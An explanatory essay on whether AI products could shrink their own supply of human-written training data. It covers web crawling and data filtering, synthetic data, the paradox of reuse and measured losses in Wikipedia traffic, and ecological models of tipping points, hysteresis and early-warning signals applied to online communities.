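# Tipping points in feedback loops between AI outputs and future training data

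## How AI systems learn from what people publish

AI systems that write, such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn largely from material that people published for one another, including encyclopedia articles, scientific papers, program code and forum posts. The use of these systems changes what people publish, and later systems learn from the result. This is a feedback loop, a chain of causes in which a change in some quantity comes back to affect that same quantity. The loop runs through the data ecosystem, meaning the people, websites, archives, companies and rules that produce, keep and supply training data.

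These systems are built around a large language model, a program that takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible continuation is. It learns to do this from examples of text.

### One answer's way into a model

Suppose a beginner asks on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers, why a short Python script never stops running. Someone replies that the script adds items to a list while looping over it, so the loop never reaches the end, and posts a corrected version. Programs called web crawlers, which follow links across the public web and save copies of what they find, can then copy the page.

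The best-known archive of such copies belongs to Common Crawl, a nonprofit founded in 2007 that publishes a new crawl about once a month, free for anyone to download. Its crawler follows robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner lists the pages crawlers should not visit. It cannot fetch everything, so it gives priority to addresses near the core of the web's link structure, which should favour a large, heavily linked forum over an obscure blog. For each page, the archive holds the server's full response and a plain-text extract. According to Common Crawl, a 2024 Mozilla Foundation study of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 found that at least 64% had been trained on filtered versions of the archive.

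Filtering matters because a raw crawl is full of menus, spam and repeated text. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes this filtering in unusual detail. The team, based at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, released six models along with their training data and code. Its software identifies each page's language, discards some pages based on their web address, cleans the text line by line, drops low-quality documents, strips out personal information and then removes duplicates. The team also gets data from Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow, as a separate collection, which it ranks above Common Crawl. If an answer appears in both, the software keeps only the Stack Exchange copy.

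Three automatic classifiers also rate the quality of the web documents, and each document's highest rating decides its tier. The team rated 6.75 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text this way, and about 1.9 trillion, or 28%, were in the top two tiers.

What survives goes into pre-training, the stage that uses most of the computing power and gives the model most of its knowledge. The model works through the answer token by token. After "the loop never reaches the" it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, so that the token the human actually wrote, "end", becomes slightly more probable. For a text of $T$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, the procedure lowers the loss

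$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.25 for "end" adds 1.39 to the sum and a probability of 0.5 adds only 0.69. No human has to label anything, since the text supplies its own correct answers. That is why developers can use it in such quantities.

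Four of the K2 models were trained on 22 trillion tokens this way. A 200-token answer is about one part in 110 billion of that, so its effect is negligible. The model learns what thousands of similar answers have in common. Nobody would therefore notice if one answer were missing, but losing most answers on a subject could leave a gap.

Companies with the strongest commercial models disclose much less, though European law now requires them to publish a summary of their training content. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists Common Crawl, pages that the company's own crawler collected up to May 2026, private datasets from partners, and synthetic data. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, has a similar list that also includes physical texts the company acquired. Both companies put their text at "more than 10 trillion"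 tokens, the highest option on the form, and neither gives the share of each source. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, complained that most providers name Common Crawl without saying which version they used and that none names the specific websites it crawled. The summaries show that the leading companies still train on the public web and still collect new pages from it, but not how much of a model's ability comes from that data.

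### Post-training and verifiable rewards

After pre-training, a model continues text rather than answering questions. Given a question, it might well produce a second one, because forum pages often list several in a row. Developers use post-training to turn the model into a usable assistant. They show it examples of good behaviour, or collect judgments about which of two responses is better, and adjust it towards the preferred kind.

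Little of this material needs to be public writing. OpenAI worked with experienced professionals to create examples of real office and expert work. It also trains on conversations from products such as ChatGPT, depending on users' settings, and Anthropic trains on chats and coding sessions if users allow it.

Some post-training needs no human examples. In training on verifiable rewards, an automatic check supplies the signal. For example, a model might make eight attempts at writing a function that removes repeated items from a list, and each attempt is run against a set of tests. If three pass, training makes the behaviour that produced those three more likely. In mathematics, a proof checker can replace the tests. For the largest K2 model, the K2 Team trained separate versions for five kinds of work, including web search and scientific reasoning, and used a verifier to score the outcomes.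 It then merged the five versions into one model.

This training reduces the dependence on public text but does not end it, for two reasons. First, if all eight attempts fail, there is nothing to reward, so the method builds on what pre-training has already put within the model's reach. Second, it needs tasks with checkable answers. *Golden Goose* (2026) notes that the supply of these is limited and that models stop improving when they train on the same ones for long. It proposes using human writing as raw material for new tasks, drawing on ordinary text that nobody could check before, including science textbooks and raw web pages. This produced over 700,000 tasks, and models that had stalled on the older ones began to improve again.

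### Synthetic data

Much the same holds for synthetic data, which is training data that a model has produced. Until recently, developers used it mostly in post-training, but by 2026 it had become a major part of pre-training too. The K2 Team made about 10 trillion synthetic tokens, and the data company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion for the models in the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026).

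About 6.5 trillion of DatologyAI's tokens are web content that a model rephrased, for instance by turning a page into questions and answers. The K2 Team used more varied methods. In one, a model solved some 250 million mathematics problems, most of them generated by simple programs, and wrote out its reasoning. In another, the team took questions from sources such as Quora and had a model write deeper follow-up questions. For each of these, the team retrieved eight matching web documents and had a model compose a new text from them, such as a lesson plan or a legal memorandum. The reply about the endless loop could easily be among those eight documents, and it would then reach the next model a second time, reworded and without its author's name.

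Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, tested how useful synthetic text is by training more than a thousand models on different mixtures. When data was plentiful, models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds ordinary web text reached a given loss five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training only on rephrased text was no faster, and training only on textbooks that a model had written from scratch gave notably worse results. The models were small, with at most 3 billion parameters, and the K2 Team has since used a share well above one third. Still, the result fits the recipes above, in which developers mostly use synthetic data to get more out of human writing and keep mixing it with the original.

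### Stock and flow

AI systems learn from both a stock of data already archived and a flow of new data that arrives in each period, and the two are easy to confuse.

Common Crawl says its archive holds over 300 billion pages. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.14 billion pages in that month's crawl, 0.7 billion of them at addresses the crawler had never visited. At that rate, a year would add 8.4 billion new addresses, or 2.8% of the archive. If the rate halved and stayed there for five years, the archive would gain 21 billion pages instead of 42 billion and reach 321 billion instead of 342 billion. That total is only 6% smaller, so the archive's size would barely reflect the drop in new pages.

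When people publish half as much as before, a great deal of new material is lost. A programming language that appears next year has no pages in the existing archive, so anything a model learns from the public web about its bugs and quirks must come from new pages. If the drop is even across subjects, half of those pages will be missing. Explanations of endless loops in Python would be as plentiful as before, because the archive must already hold many of them.

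The figures are rough, because a new address may hold an old text and a page the crawler has seen before may carry new comments. Two thirds of the August pages were repeat visits, so the 300 billion must also count many pages more than once, and the true ratio of flow to stock is probably higher than 2.8% a year. Even so, a fall in the flow would show up in recent data before it showed up in the total.

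### The loop and its two routes

A company trains a model on the stock and flow of published text and releases it. People who use the model publish different things than they would have without it. Crawlers collect what they publish, and the next model trains on it, which completes the feedback loop. The model affects the flow in two ways.

One route is contamination, in which AI-written material enters the training data of later models. Someone with a travel blog asks a chatbot for "ten things to do in Porto" and posts the result unchanged. The next crawl collects the post, and a quality filter may not remove it because the text is fluent. The post is also synthetic data, but nobody chose it for training. When the K2 Team had a model write programming exercises, 73% of them ended with "Good luck!", often followed by a rocket emoji. The team knew where the text came from, spotted the habit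 and removed it. A developer who finds the Porto page in a crawl doesn't know that a model wrote it. The fear is that contamination will lead to model collapse, in which models trained over successive generations on model outputs lose diversity or accuracy.

The other route is displacement, the loss of public human contributions because people turn to an AI product instead. A few years ago, someone whose washing machine showed an error code might have posted the code on a repair forum, and a stranger might have replied that the drain filter was blocked. Today the owner asks a chatbot and cleans the filter. The question, the answer and the confirmation that it worked never reach the public web, although nothing false or machine-written has been added to it. Programmers have made the same switch, and new questions on Stack Overflow have fallen steeply since ChatGPT appeared in 2022. The exchange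 may survive in a chat log that the chatbot's operator may be able to train on, but it is unavailable to Common Crawl, rival developers and anyone who later searches the web for the same error code.

Neither route has to end badly. If models answer questions about a new programming language poorly because hardly anyone has discussed it in public, programmers have a reason to go back to the forum, and the supply of public discussion recovers. But if knowledgeable people have stopped reading the forum by then, returning beginners get no reply and go back to the chatbot despite its poor answers. Can the loop pass a point after which the supply of useful data keeps falling and is hard to restore, even once the loss is obvious to everyone?

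## The argument that AI products could shrink their own data supply

In *Tipping Points for Content Ecosystems*, Vincent, Thebault-Spieker and Desprez (2025) argued that "powerful AI" might not come to exist, because the AI products already in use could leave too little human writing to train better ones. They were responding to a widely read essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who assumed that powerful AI would exist and described what it might do for the world.

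Their reasoning starts from the claim that AI progress depends on new human contributions, however good the algorithms and data centres become. Contributors come from the people who look things up on sites like Stack Overflow and Wikipedia, a small share of whom end up writing something themselves. AI products cause displacement by drawing these visitors away, and contamination by filling the web with AI-written text. If AI also costs people their jobs or lowers their pay, they may have less time to answer strangers' questions or correct a map on OpenStreetMap. The damage may be permanent. That would make it a tipping point, which Vincent and colleagues describe as a threshold that is difficult or impossible to come back from.

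The step about free time is the weakest. Vincent and colleagues cite research on AI and inequality but no evidence that people under economic pressure contribute less, and someone who has lost a job might well have more time for Wikipedia. The claim about progress matters most, because if better AI does not need new public writing, AI would still improve even if the rest of the argument were true. The claims about visitors have the longest history, and researchers have tested some of them.

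### The paradox of reuse

The worry began with Wikipedia and Google. *Wikimedia, the commons, and the new AI knowledge loop* (Tarkowski and Valdelli, 2026) describes how the two sites helped each other grow. Editors wrote articles, Google ranked them highly, people clicked through, and a few of those readers became editors or gave money. This self-reinforcing loop benefited Wikipedia, although nobody has measured precisely by how much.

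In 2012 Google began showing panels of facts and short summaries beside its search results, and much of their content came from Wikipedia. Someone who wanted a singer's date of birth could now read it on the results page. In this way, Wikipedia supplies material to products that then reduce people's need to visit it. Dario Taraborelli, then head of research at the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, named this problem the "paradox of reuse" in his talk *The Sum of All Human Knowledge in the Age of Machines* (2015).

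*The Substantial Interdependence of Wikipedia and Google* (McMahon, Johnson and Hecht, 2017) reports two experiments using a browser extension that secretly removed Wikipedia material from Google's results pages. In the first, 22 people from a university community used the extension on their own computers for two to three weeks, and it switched at random between versions of the results from one search session to the next. People clicked on something 26.1% of the time when a results page had Wikipedia links, but only 14.0% of the time when the extension hid those links, so Google seems to have been much less useful without Wikipedia. The drop was only marginally significant once the analysis allowed for differences between participants. Wikipedia also depended on Google, since 84.5% of the 298 visits to Wikipedia came through the search engine.

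In the second experiment, McMahon and colleagues recruited 224 people online and gave each of them seven things to look up. Google's panels of Wikipedia content nearly halved the share of searches that led to a Wikipedia visit, from 20.5% when the extension hid them to 11.1% when they were shown. People were also more likely to credit Google as the source of the facts when the panels were shown (52%) than when they were hidden (9%).

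McMahon and colleagues report that some people feared a "death spiral", in which fewer visitors would mean fewer editors and donations, then worse articles, and finally worse material for Google. Their experiments support only the first step, in which panels reduce visits. The experiments did not measure edits, used small samples, and included no phone searches. McMahon and colleagues also cite data from August 2015 showing a slight rise in Google's share of Wikipedia's traffic. In *How we can understand, and react to, the complicated impacts of AI*, Vincent and Pham write that the search engines had a fairly simple fix, which was to credit Wikipedia again and make the link prominent.

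Vincent applied the paradox to chatbots within days of ChatGPT's release, in a post on the blog nmvg, *The Paradox of Reuse, Language Models Edition* (2022). The stakes looked higher than with search engines because chatbot users see fewer links, and the answers draw on Stack Exchange, Reddit, other forums and academic papers as well as Wikipedia. Vincent imagined 100 people who search for the answer to a programming question, one of whom goes on to contribute to Stack Exchange. If all 100 ask a chatbot instead, Stack Exchange could lose that contributor.

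A few months later, in nmvg's *Data Leverage Recap* (2023), Vincent asked more directly whether GPT-4 could make it harder to train GPT-5. He acknowledged that the worry rests on assumptions about how people use chatbots and websites. If chatbots mostly answered questions that others had already asked, volunteers would have more time for the interesting ones, and the sites might benefit. Vincent thought this unlikely without substantial effort.

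Newer measurements support the claim that AI answers take visitors away, though the size of the effect is uncertain. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, studied Google's AI Overviews, which place a generated answer above the ordinary links. Google made them standard for US users in May 2024 but introduced them in the European Union only in early 2025, so the study compared English Wikipedia articles with the German and French versions of the same articles, using about half a million pairs for each language. By the end of 2024, monthly visits from search engines to the English articles had fallen by 5.45% relative to the German ones and 4.82% relative to the French ones, a loss of roughly 100 million visits a month. The effect on people who actually saw a summary is probably larger, because only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic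 comes from the United States and Google showed summaries for only some searches.

Wikipedia's total losses are much bigger than 5%. The Signpost (2026), a newspaper by and for Wikipedia's editors, cites outside estimates that visits fell by 23% between 2022 and 2025. AI Overviews cannot explain any part of this decline that came before their launch. The Signpost's writer doubts that AI summaries are the main cause and suspects a generational change. Tarkowski and Valdelli attribute nearly all of the loss to fewer referrals from search engines, but the underlying cause remains unclear, since people may be asking chatbots or watching videos instead of searching.

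Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan mention another team's finding that comments on Reddit increased after AI Overviews arrived, perhaps because the summaries link to Reddit so often. Depending on its design, an AI product can send people to a site or keep them away.

### The invented site

How much data does a lost visit cost? Vincent and colleagues made up a site to work this out. They called it StackipediaXiv, a blend of Stack Exchange, Wikipedia and the paper archive arXiv, and gave it round numbers. It takes 100 visits to get one contribution and 100 contributions to get one "especially good" document, which is 600 tokens long. Each visit therefore yields

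$$\frac{600}{100 \times 100} = 0.06 \text{ tokens}$$

of especially good text. With 10 million visits a month, the site gets 100 million visits in ten months. These produce a million contributions, of which 10,000 are especially good, for a total of 6 million tokens.

Even a small language model needs far more than that. Vincent and colleagues set a target of 6 billion tokens, close to what they say Microsoft used for its small models Phi-1 and Phi-1.5. At 0.06 tokens per visit, this takes 100 billion visits. The post mistakenly describes the increase as a thousandfold rise in monthly visits, from 10 million to 100 billion. A thousandfold rise would bring monthly visits to 10 billion, and 100 billion is the total for all ten months. The final result is still right, and even 10 billion visits a month is about 39 times the 257 million that the post gives for Stack Overflow.

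The figure of 100 visits per contribution is probably too low. It comes from an old rule of thumb that 1% of an online community contributes, and from a ratio of about 800 million page views to 8 million posts on Stack Exchange. But the post also says that Stack Overflow received about 240,000 posts a month, and 257 million visits for 240,000 posts is about 1,070 visits per post. Stack Overflow's *State of the Stack 2019* (2019) reports over 9 billion page views across the whole network in 2018, and 4.5 million questions and answers on Stack Overflow alone. Its *Year in Review 2015* (2016) shows that the network's other sites added about 2.3 million in 2015. If they added as many in 2018, the network had about 1,300 page views per post. Nine billion page views a year is 750 million a month, which is close to the 800 million in the example, so the ratio of 100 may come from dividing one month's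 page views by a year's posts.

With 1,000 visits per contribution, each visit yields only 0.006 tokens, so reaching the target of 6 billion tokens takes a trillion visits. That is ten times as much traffic for the same amount of good data, but a given percentage fall in traffic still has the same proportional effect on the data supply.

Vincent and colleagues then imagine that in 2030 either traffic has halved or it now takes 200 visits to get one contribution. Both could happen at once.

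| | Visits in ten months | Visits per contribution | Especially good tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 100 billion | 100 | 6 billion |
| Half the traffic | 50 billion | 100 | 3 billion |
| Half the conversion rate | 100 billion | 200 | 3 billion |
| Both | 50 billion | 200 | 1.5 billion |

A 5% loss of visits, about what Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan measured, would leave 5.7 billion tokens.

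### A proportional fall and a remaining stock

These losses are serious, but they don't involve a tipping point. The example multiplies visits by fixed rates, so 10% fewer visits always means 10% less data, however busy the site is. If the visitors return, so does the data. The example also includes no way for a shortage of documents to drive away more visitors. At least one of the fixed rates would have to change with traffic for a threshold to appear. For instance, the best contributors might leave once the site became too quiet, and the remaining visitors would then find fewer good answers and leave too. Vincent and colleagues call their example a toy and a first pass at an "ecological" model, and they wanted to follow it with proper simulations.

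Who leaves also matters. If half of a site's contributions vanished, but all of them were routine questions already answered elsewhere, the site would lose none of its especially good documents. Vincent and Pham acknowledge that a few people have always done most of the work on such sites. But they think luck plays a part in which contributions turn out to be valuable, so a site needs a large crowd to produce the rare excellent ones. If they are right, losing casual contributors does more harm than you would expect from the quality of their average post.

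Vincent and colleagues go further, saying that in all of these scenarios the AI of 2030 starts to look weaker than the AI of 2024. This does not follow, because the old documents are still there. Suppose the 2024 model trained on 6 billion especially good tokens, and by 2030 the site has produced only 3 billion more instead of another 6 billion. The new model can train on 9 billion tokens, which is 25% less than the 12 billion it could have had but 50% more than the 2024 model had. If the new model still came out worse, its developer could keep using the old one.

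The stronger claim could still hold under assumptions that the arithmetic does not include. Vincent and colleagues imagine measuring AI by an index of its usefulness that includes "dynamic" benchmarks, presumably tests that change as the world does. On such tests, a model with too little recent data could do worse in 2030 than the 2024 model did in 2024. Archives could also become unavailable, for example if their owners withdrew them. AI-written text could degrade the new data, although a developer who noticed this could leave that data out.

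### The authors' caveats and a later revision

Vincent and colleagues labelled their post an early draft and said some of it was speculative. The decline in online activity could reverse, they wrote, or new platforms and training methods could make it less important. Reinforcement learning might make up for some of the loss, and companies might pay people for equivalent data. They added that some reduction in contributions does not mean "we're completely doomed". But they argued that the world might permanently lose certain AI capabilities, or get them much later, because people never wrote the material those capabilities depended on.

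By 2026, Stack Overflow and Wikipedia had lost much of their traffic or activity, but AI was still getting better. Vincent and Pham ask why it is not already getting worse. They allow that it may be too soon for the harm to show, but their main answer is that people's contributions now go elsewhere. When a programmer fixes a bug with a coding agent, an AI system that can run commands and edit files, the session leaves a record of what failed and what finally worked. That record can be more detailed than a forum post and, like a chat log, it often goes to the AI company instead of the public web.

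Vincent and Pham therefore separate how much effort people put into producing knowledge from how much of the result becomes public, which the 2025 argument had treated as one thing. They suspect the effort may even be increasing while the public share shrinks. They call this a "quasi-enclosure", a term from the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen. The public still benefits, because AI companies sell access to their models cheaply or give it away, but they could raise prices or cut off access at any time. If this is right, the leading companies' supply of data need not shrink, and the shortage would affect smaller developers, academic researchers and anyone else who relies on the public web.

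## What makes a decline a tipping point

Vincent and colleagues took the term "tipping point" from ecology, citing *Ecosystem tipping points in an evolving world* (Dakos, Matthews and colleagues, 2019). Ecologists use it for a collapse that can't be reversed just by restoring the conditions that existed immediately before it. A lake can lose nearly all its life, or a web forum nearly all its activity, without passing a tipping point if it recovers once conditions improve a little.

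### A lake with two stable states

The standard example of a tipping point is a shallow lake that receives too much phosphorus. *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems* (Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues, 2001) describes such a lake as clear at first, with plants growing underwater. Phosphorus can build up with hardly any effect on the water's clarity until it passes a critical level. Then the lake abruptly turns murky and most of the plants disappear.

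Until then, the plants had been keeping the water clear. They take up nutrients, hold the mud in place and shelter the water fleas that eat algae. Clear water lets in the light that plants need, so each sustains the other. A murky lake also maintains itself, because fish eat the unprotected water fleas and stir up mud as they look for food, which keeps the water too dark for plants.

Over a range of phosphorus levels, the lake can therefore be clear or murky depending on its history. Both conditions are stable states, meaning the lake returns to whichever state it was in after a small disturbance. If someone pulls up a few plants in a clear lake, they grow back. If a herbicide kills most of them, the lake may cross a threshold and then become murky, even though the phosphorus level has not changed. That threshold is a tipping point, and so is the critical phosphorus level at which the clear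 state stops existing.

The lake also shows hysteresis, meaning that undoing the shift takes a larger change in conditions than causing it did. In Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands, the plants disappeared in the late 1960s and early 1970s as phosphorus rose. They returned only in the 1990s, when phosphorus was much lower than when they had vanished. Scheffer and colleagues report that removing most of the fish once can also bring a lake back to a lasting clear state, as long as the phosphorus level is not too high.

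Davidson, Sayer and colleagues (2023) challenged the lake example in *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns*, which examined 902 shallow lakes in Denmark and the United States. If the lakes had two stable states, their algae levels should have formed two clusters, and averaging over several years should have made the clusters clearer. Instead, the levels formed a single continuous spread. In the 99 lakes with five years of data, phosphorus explained about 70% of the variation in algae in single years and 83% in five-year averages, which suggests a gradual response. None of the lakes had an average depth of more than 3 metres. According to *Mowing Submerged Macrophytes in Shallow Lakes with Alternative Stable States*, a lake simulation called PCLake produces two states most readily in lakes less than 4 metres deep, so these lakes should have been a good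 place to find them. Some individual lakes may still behave like Veluwe, but tipping points seem to be rarer in lakes than the textbooks imply.

### Declines without a tipping point

A community can shrink badly in several ways that don't involve a tipping point. One is a steady decline in proportion to its cause, as on the hypothetical site that Vincent and colleagues describe. Such a decline has no threshold, however long it lasts.

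A sudden drop may simply have a sudden cause. Suppose a forum starts charging for membership and half its members leave the next day. If they come back when the forum drops the fee, the forum had not passed a tipping point. Similarly, a one-off shock, such as a server failure that keeps a site offline for a month, causes a tipping point only if it pushes the community past a threshold, so that people keep leaving after the site is back.

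Some responses are steep but reversible. A forum might change little under slightly stricter posting rules, then lose most of its newcomers when the rules tighten further. If relaxing the rules brings activity back along the same path, the response was steep but had no hysteresis.

Habit and cost can be mistaken for a tipping point because they also keep people from returning. A programmer who has paid for a year of an AI subscription and forgotten their forum password may stay away even if the AI gets worse. But these reasons don't depend on what other people do, so if a campaign persuades 1,000 such people to return, the forum gains only those 1,000. With a tipping point, 1,000 returning members might make the forum useful enough to attract thousands more without further campaigning. The distinction doesn't hold when the habit is to go wherever everyone else goes, because that is a self-reinforcing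 feedback and can produce its own tipping point.

### A community in one equation

A small model makes the idea exact. It is an illustration and is fitted to no real community. Its form comes from a minimal model that Scheffer and colleagues used for lakes and deserts, where the variable was something unwanted, such as algae. Here it is the size $x$ of a community of contributors:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{x^2}{1+x^2} - mx.$$

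The first term is recruitment. In a small community, doubling the membership roughly quadruples recruitment, possibly because twice as many members attract twice as many visitors, and each visitor is twice as likely to get an answer and stay. In a large community, recruitment levels off because nearly everyone who might be interested has already joined. The units are arbitrary, and a community of size 1 recruits at half the maximum rate. The second term is loss, where $m$ is the share of members who leave per unit of time. An AI product that draws members away raises $m$.

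The community stops changing when recruitment equals loss. This happens at $x = 0$ and, if $m$ is no more than 0.5, at

$$x = \frac{1 \pm \sqrt{1-4m^2}}{2m}.$$

At $m = 0.4$ the formula gives 0.5 and 2. A community of size 0.6 recruits 0.265 and loses 0.240 per unit of time, so it grows towards 2. A community of size 0.4 recruits 0.138 and loses 0.160, so it shrinks towards 0. The stable states are therefore 0 and 2, and 0.5 is the threshold between them. With $m$ unchanged, a community cut from 2 to 0.6 by a bad year recovers, but one cut to 0.4 eventually dies out.

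As $m$ rises, the larger stable state shrinks and the threshold grows, until they meet at size 1 when $m$ reaches 0.5. Above that, only 0 survives. (It is a coincidence that the number 0.5 appears both as a size and as a loss rate.)

An empty community in this version can never restart, because nobody is there to recruit anyone. Real sites usually have a few people who turn up regardless, so a constant inflow of 0.05 newcomers is more realistic:

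$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 0.05 + \frac{x^2}{1+x^2} - mx.$$

Suppose $m$ slowly rises from 0.40 to 0.56 and then slowly falls again, giving the community time to settle at each level.

| Loss rate $m$ | Size as $m$ rises | Size as $m$ falls again |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 0.45 | 1.82 | 0.18 |
| 0.50 | 1.46 | 0.14 |
| 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The community collapses when the loss rate $m$ rises above about 0.553, and it recovers only when $m$ falls below about 0.435. Between those two values, the community has two stable states. If an AI product raised $m$ from 0.45 to 0.56 and the company later withdrew it, $m$ would return to 0.45 but the community would stay at 0.18, a tenth of its former size. If $m$ had been 0.40 before the product arrived, the community would recover fully after the withdrawal. Whether the damage lasts therefore depends partly on the initial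 loss rate.

The equivalent of removing the fish is a temporary campaign to enlarge the community. At $m = 0.45$ the threshold is 0.33, so a campaign that raised the community from 0.18 to 0.4 would start it growing again, and it would reach 1.82 without further help.

The result depends on how strongly size affects recruitment. If recruitment is $x/(1+x)$ and there is no constant inflow, a larger community still recruits more people, but doubling a small one only doubles its recruitment. The stable size is then $1/m - 1$, which falls from 1.5 at $m = 0.4$ to 1 at $m = 0.5$ and reaches zero at $m = 1$. If $m$ falls again while a few members remain, the community grows back along the same path. Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) found this kind of collapse in three models of honeybee colonies in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*. The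 colonies shrink to nothing as foraging bees die faster, but they have no second stable state alongside the healthy one. A community with self-reinforcing feedback can therefore disappear without hysteresis.

There is some evidence that recruitment in real online communities has a threshold. *Emergence of online communities* (2017) reports that, across several platforms, communities below a critical size had low and sporadic activity, while members of larger ones increasingly responded to one another. *Activity Dynamics in Collaboration Networks* (2015) uses a similar idea of critical mass, the point at which a site's activity sustains itself. Neither paper shows whether a large community that falls below the critical size would stay small after the cause of its decline had gone.

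The equation also leaves out how fast conditions change. *Phase tipping* distinguishes tipping caused by crossing a critical level from tipping caused by conditions that change too fast for a system to keep up. A forum might be able to replace half its moderators over ten years but not over one month.

The equation's rules also never change, whereas living things adapt. Dakos and colleagues argue that evolution affects the balance of feedbacks behind tipping points in nature. People can adapt much faster than most species evolve. For example, the people running a struggling forum could merge it with another, which might keep the combined forum above the threshold.

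### What a falling curve leaves open

Suppose a site's monthly questions fall from 100,000 to 10,000 in three years. The site may have passed a tipping point, but it may also be following a cause that grew just as fast, or responding steeply but reversibly. All three could produce the same curve, which shows $x$ over time but doesn't show what would happen if $m$ fell.

Ecologists also struggle to show that a decline is a tipping point, even with much better records. *Catastrophic regime shifts in ecosystems* (Scheffer and Carpenter, 2003) concludes that field data can hint at alternative stable states but can never be conclusive. The statistical tests it describes need long records with many shifts, but a website usually collapses only once.

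In *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) studied plant-like and animal plankton separately in nine lakes. They looked for abrupt shifts over time and in response to environmental conditions, two distinct clusters of values, and signs of hysteresis. Only four of the 18 records met their requirements for a tipping point, although many of the others had sudden jumps. Those four classifications are a best guess, because the researchers had no experiments to confirm them.

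A curve that has barely fallen can be misleading too. On Caribbean coral reefs, heavy fishing removed the fish that ate algae, but sea urchins ate the algae instead and the reefs still looked healthy. Then a disease killed the urchins and algae covered the coral. Fishing was also to blame, because it had left the reefs depending on a single kind of animal. A forum could likewise lose many of its experts over several years while the few who stayed kept answering every question. If those few left when a new chatbot came out, the chatbot would look like the only cause of the forum's decline.

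### Early-warning signals

In theory, some tipping points can be detected in advance. As a system approaches the point where its current stable state disappears, it recovers more slowly from small disturbances. Ecologists call this critical slowing down. For example, activity on a healthy forum might return to normal a week after the summer holidays, but take months to recover if the forum is close to a tipping point.

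The community model with its constant inflow shows why. When the community is slightly below its stable size, the gap closes at a rate

$$\alpha = m - \frac{2x}{(1+x^2)^2},$$

which is the loss rate minus the slope of the recruitment curve. At $m = 0.40$ this rate is 0.27, and about two thirds of the gap closes in 3.7 units of time. At $m = 0.55$ the stable size is 1 and the rate is $0.55 - 0.50 = 0.05$, so the same recovery takes 20 units.

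Nobody needs to disturb a system on purpose to see this, because random events disturb it constantly. When recovery is slow, their effects pile up and fluctuations get larger. Each measurement also resembles the previous one more closely, a property known as autocorrelation. For small random disturbances of strength $\sigma$, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026), in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, give the standard approximations

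$$\text{variance} = \frac{\sigma^2}{2\alpha}, \qquad \text{autocorrelation over a time } \Delta = e^{-\alpha\Delta}.$$

Between $m = 0.40$ and $m = 0.55$, the variance in the community model grows more than fivefold, and the autocorrelation over one unit of time rises from 0.76 to 0.95. Most of the change comes after $m = 0.50$, where the variance is only a third higher than at $m = 0.40$.

These signals have performed poorly outside simulations. In the lake data, O'Brien and colleagues found that most of them did no better than chance. Proverbio and colleagues tested them on temperature records from ten beehives in northern Italy, five of which had a mite infestation and later collapsed. They scored each signal on how well it separated the hives that collapsed from those that survived, with 1 being perfect and 0.5 no better than guessing. In the daily data, variance scored 0.32 and autocorrelation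 0.48. Average temperature did better, but still scored only 0.66 on the more detailed of the two datasets. Ten hives are too few for precise scores. In simulations, a year of data was never enough for a lasting signal, and even with frequent measurements it took about 1,600 days to detect one. Four years of monthly question counts from a forum would provide only 48 measurements.

The signals can also appear before changes that are not catastrophic, and they can fail to appear before a collapse caused by a shock or very rapid change, as Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes explain in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (2026). Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen show that the signals can stay hidden until very late if the measurements mix the weakening part of a system with stable parts. For example, someone who tracked a forum's total page views, most of them from people reading old answers,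 could easily miss that its experts were taking longer and longer to return after each quiet spell.

### A checklist for a real tipping point

Better evidence would come from combining records with experiments and models. Ruling out a tipping point is even harder than finding one, since it means showing that a system ends up in the same state wherever it starts. Scheffer and Carpenter ask who should bear the burden of proof, because wrongly assuming that there is no tipping point could lead people to believe that damage is easy to reverse. A claim that AI has pushed a community past a tipping point would still need evidence for three things:

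1. **A self-reinforcing mechanism that is strong enough.** People leaving a forum for a chatbot are only the initial push. The evidence must show that their departure makes others leave, for instance because questions go unanswered, and that this effect is large enough to keep the decline going. Scheffer and Carpenter stress that a weak feedback of this kind does not create a second stable state.

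2. **Two possible states under the same conditions.** Among flooded gravel pits in one part of the UK, some settled into a clear state and others into a murky one, depending on how workers had dug them, and they stayed that way for decades. The equivalent would be two forums with similar subjects, rules and competition from chatbots, one busy and one nearly empty, with each returning to its usual level after a small disturbance. Researchers would have to rule out hidden differences, such as one very active moderator.

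3. **Failure to recover when the cause is removed.** If a chatbot became unavailable or much more expensive, would people start posting again? The test needs patience, because any system that responds slowly will lag behind its cause, and the lag can look like hysteresis. An apparently lasting change can also wear off. After a reduction in its fish stock, Lake Zwemlust in the Netherlands stayed clear for six years before it began to turn murky again. To separate a tipping point from habit, a site could run a temporary recruitment campaign and see whether the community keeps growing after the campaign ends.

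## When training on AI-written data degrades a model

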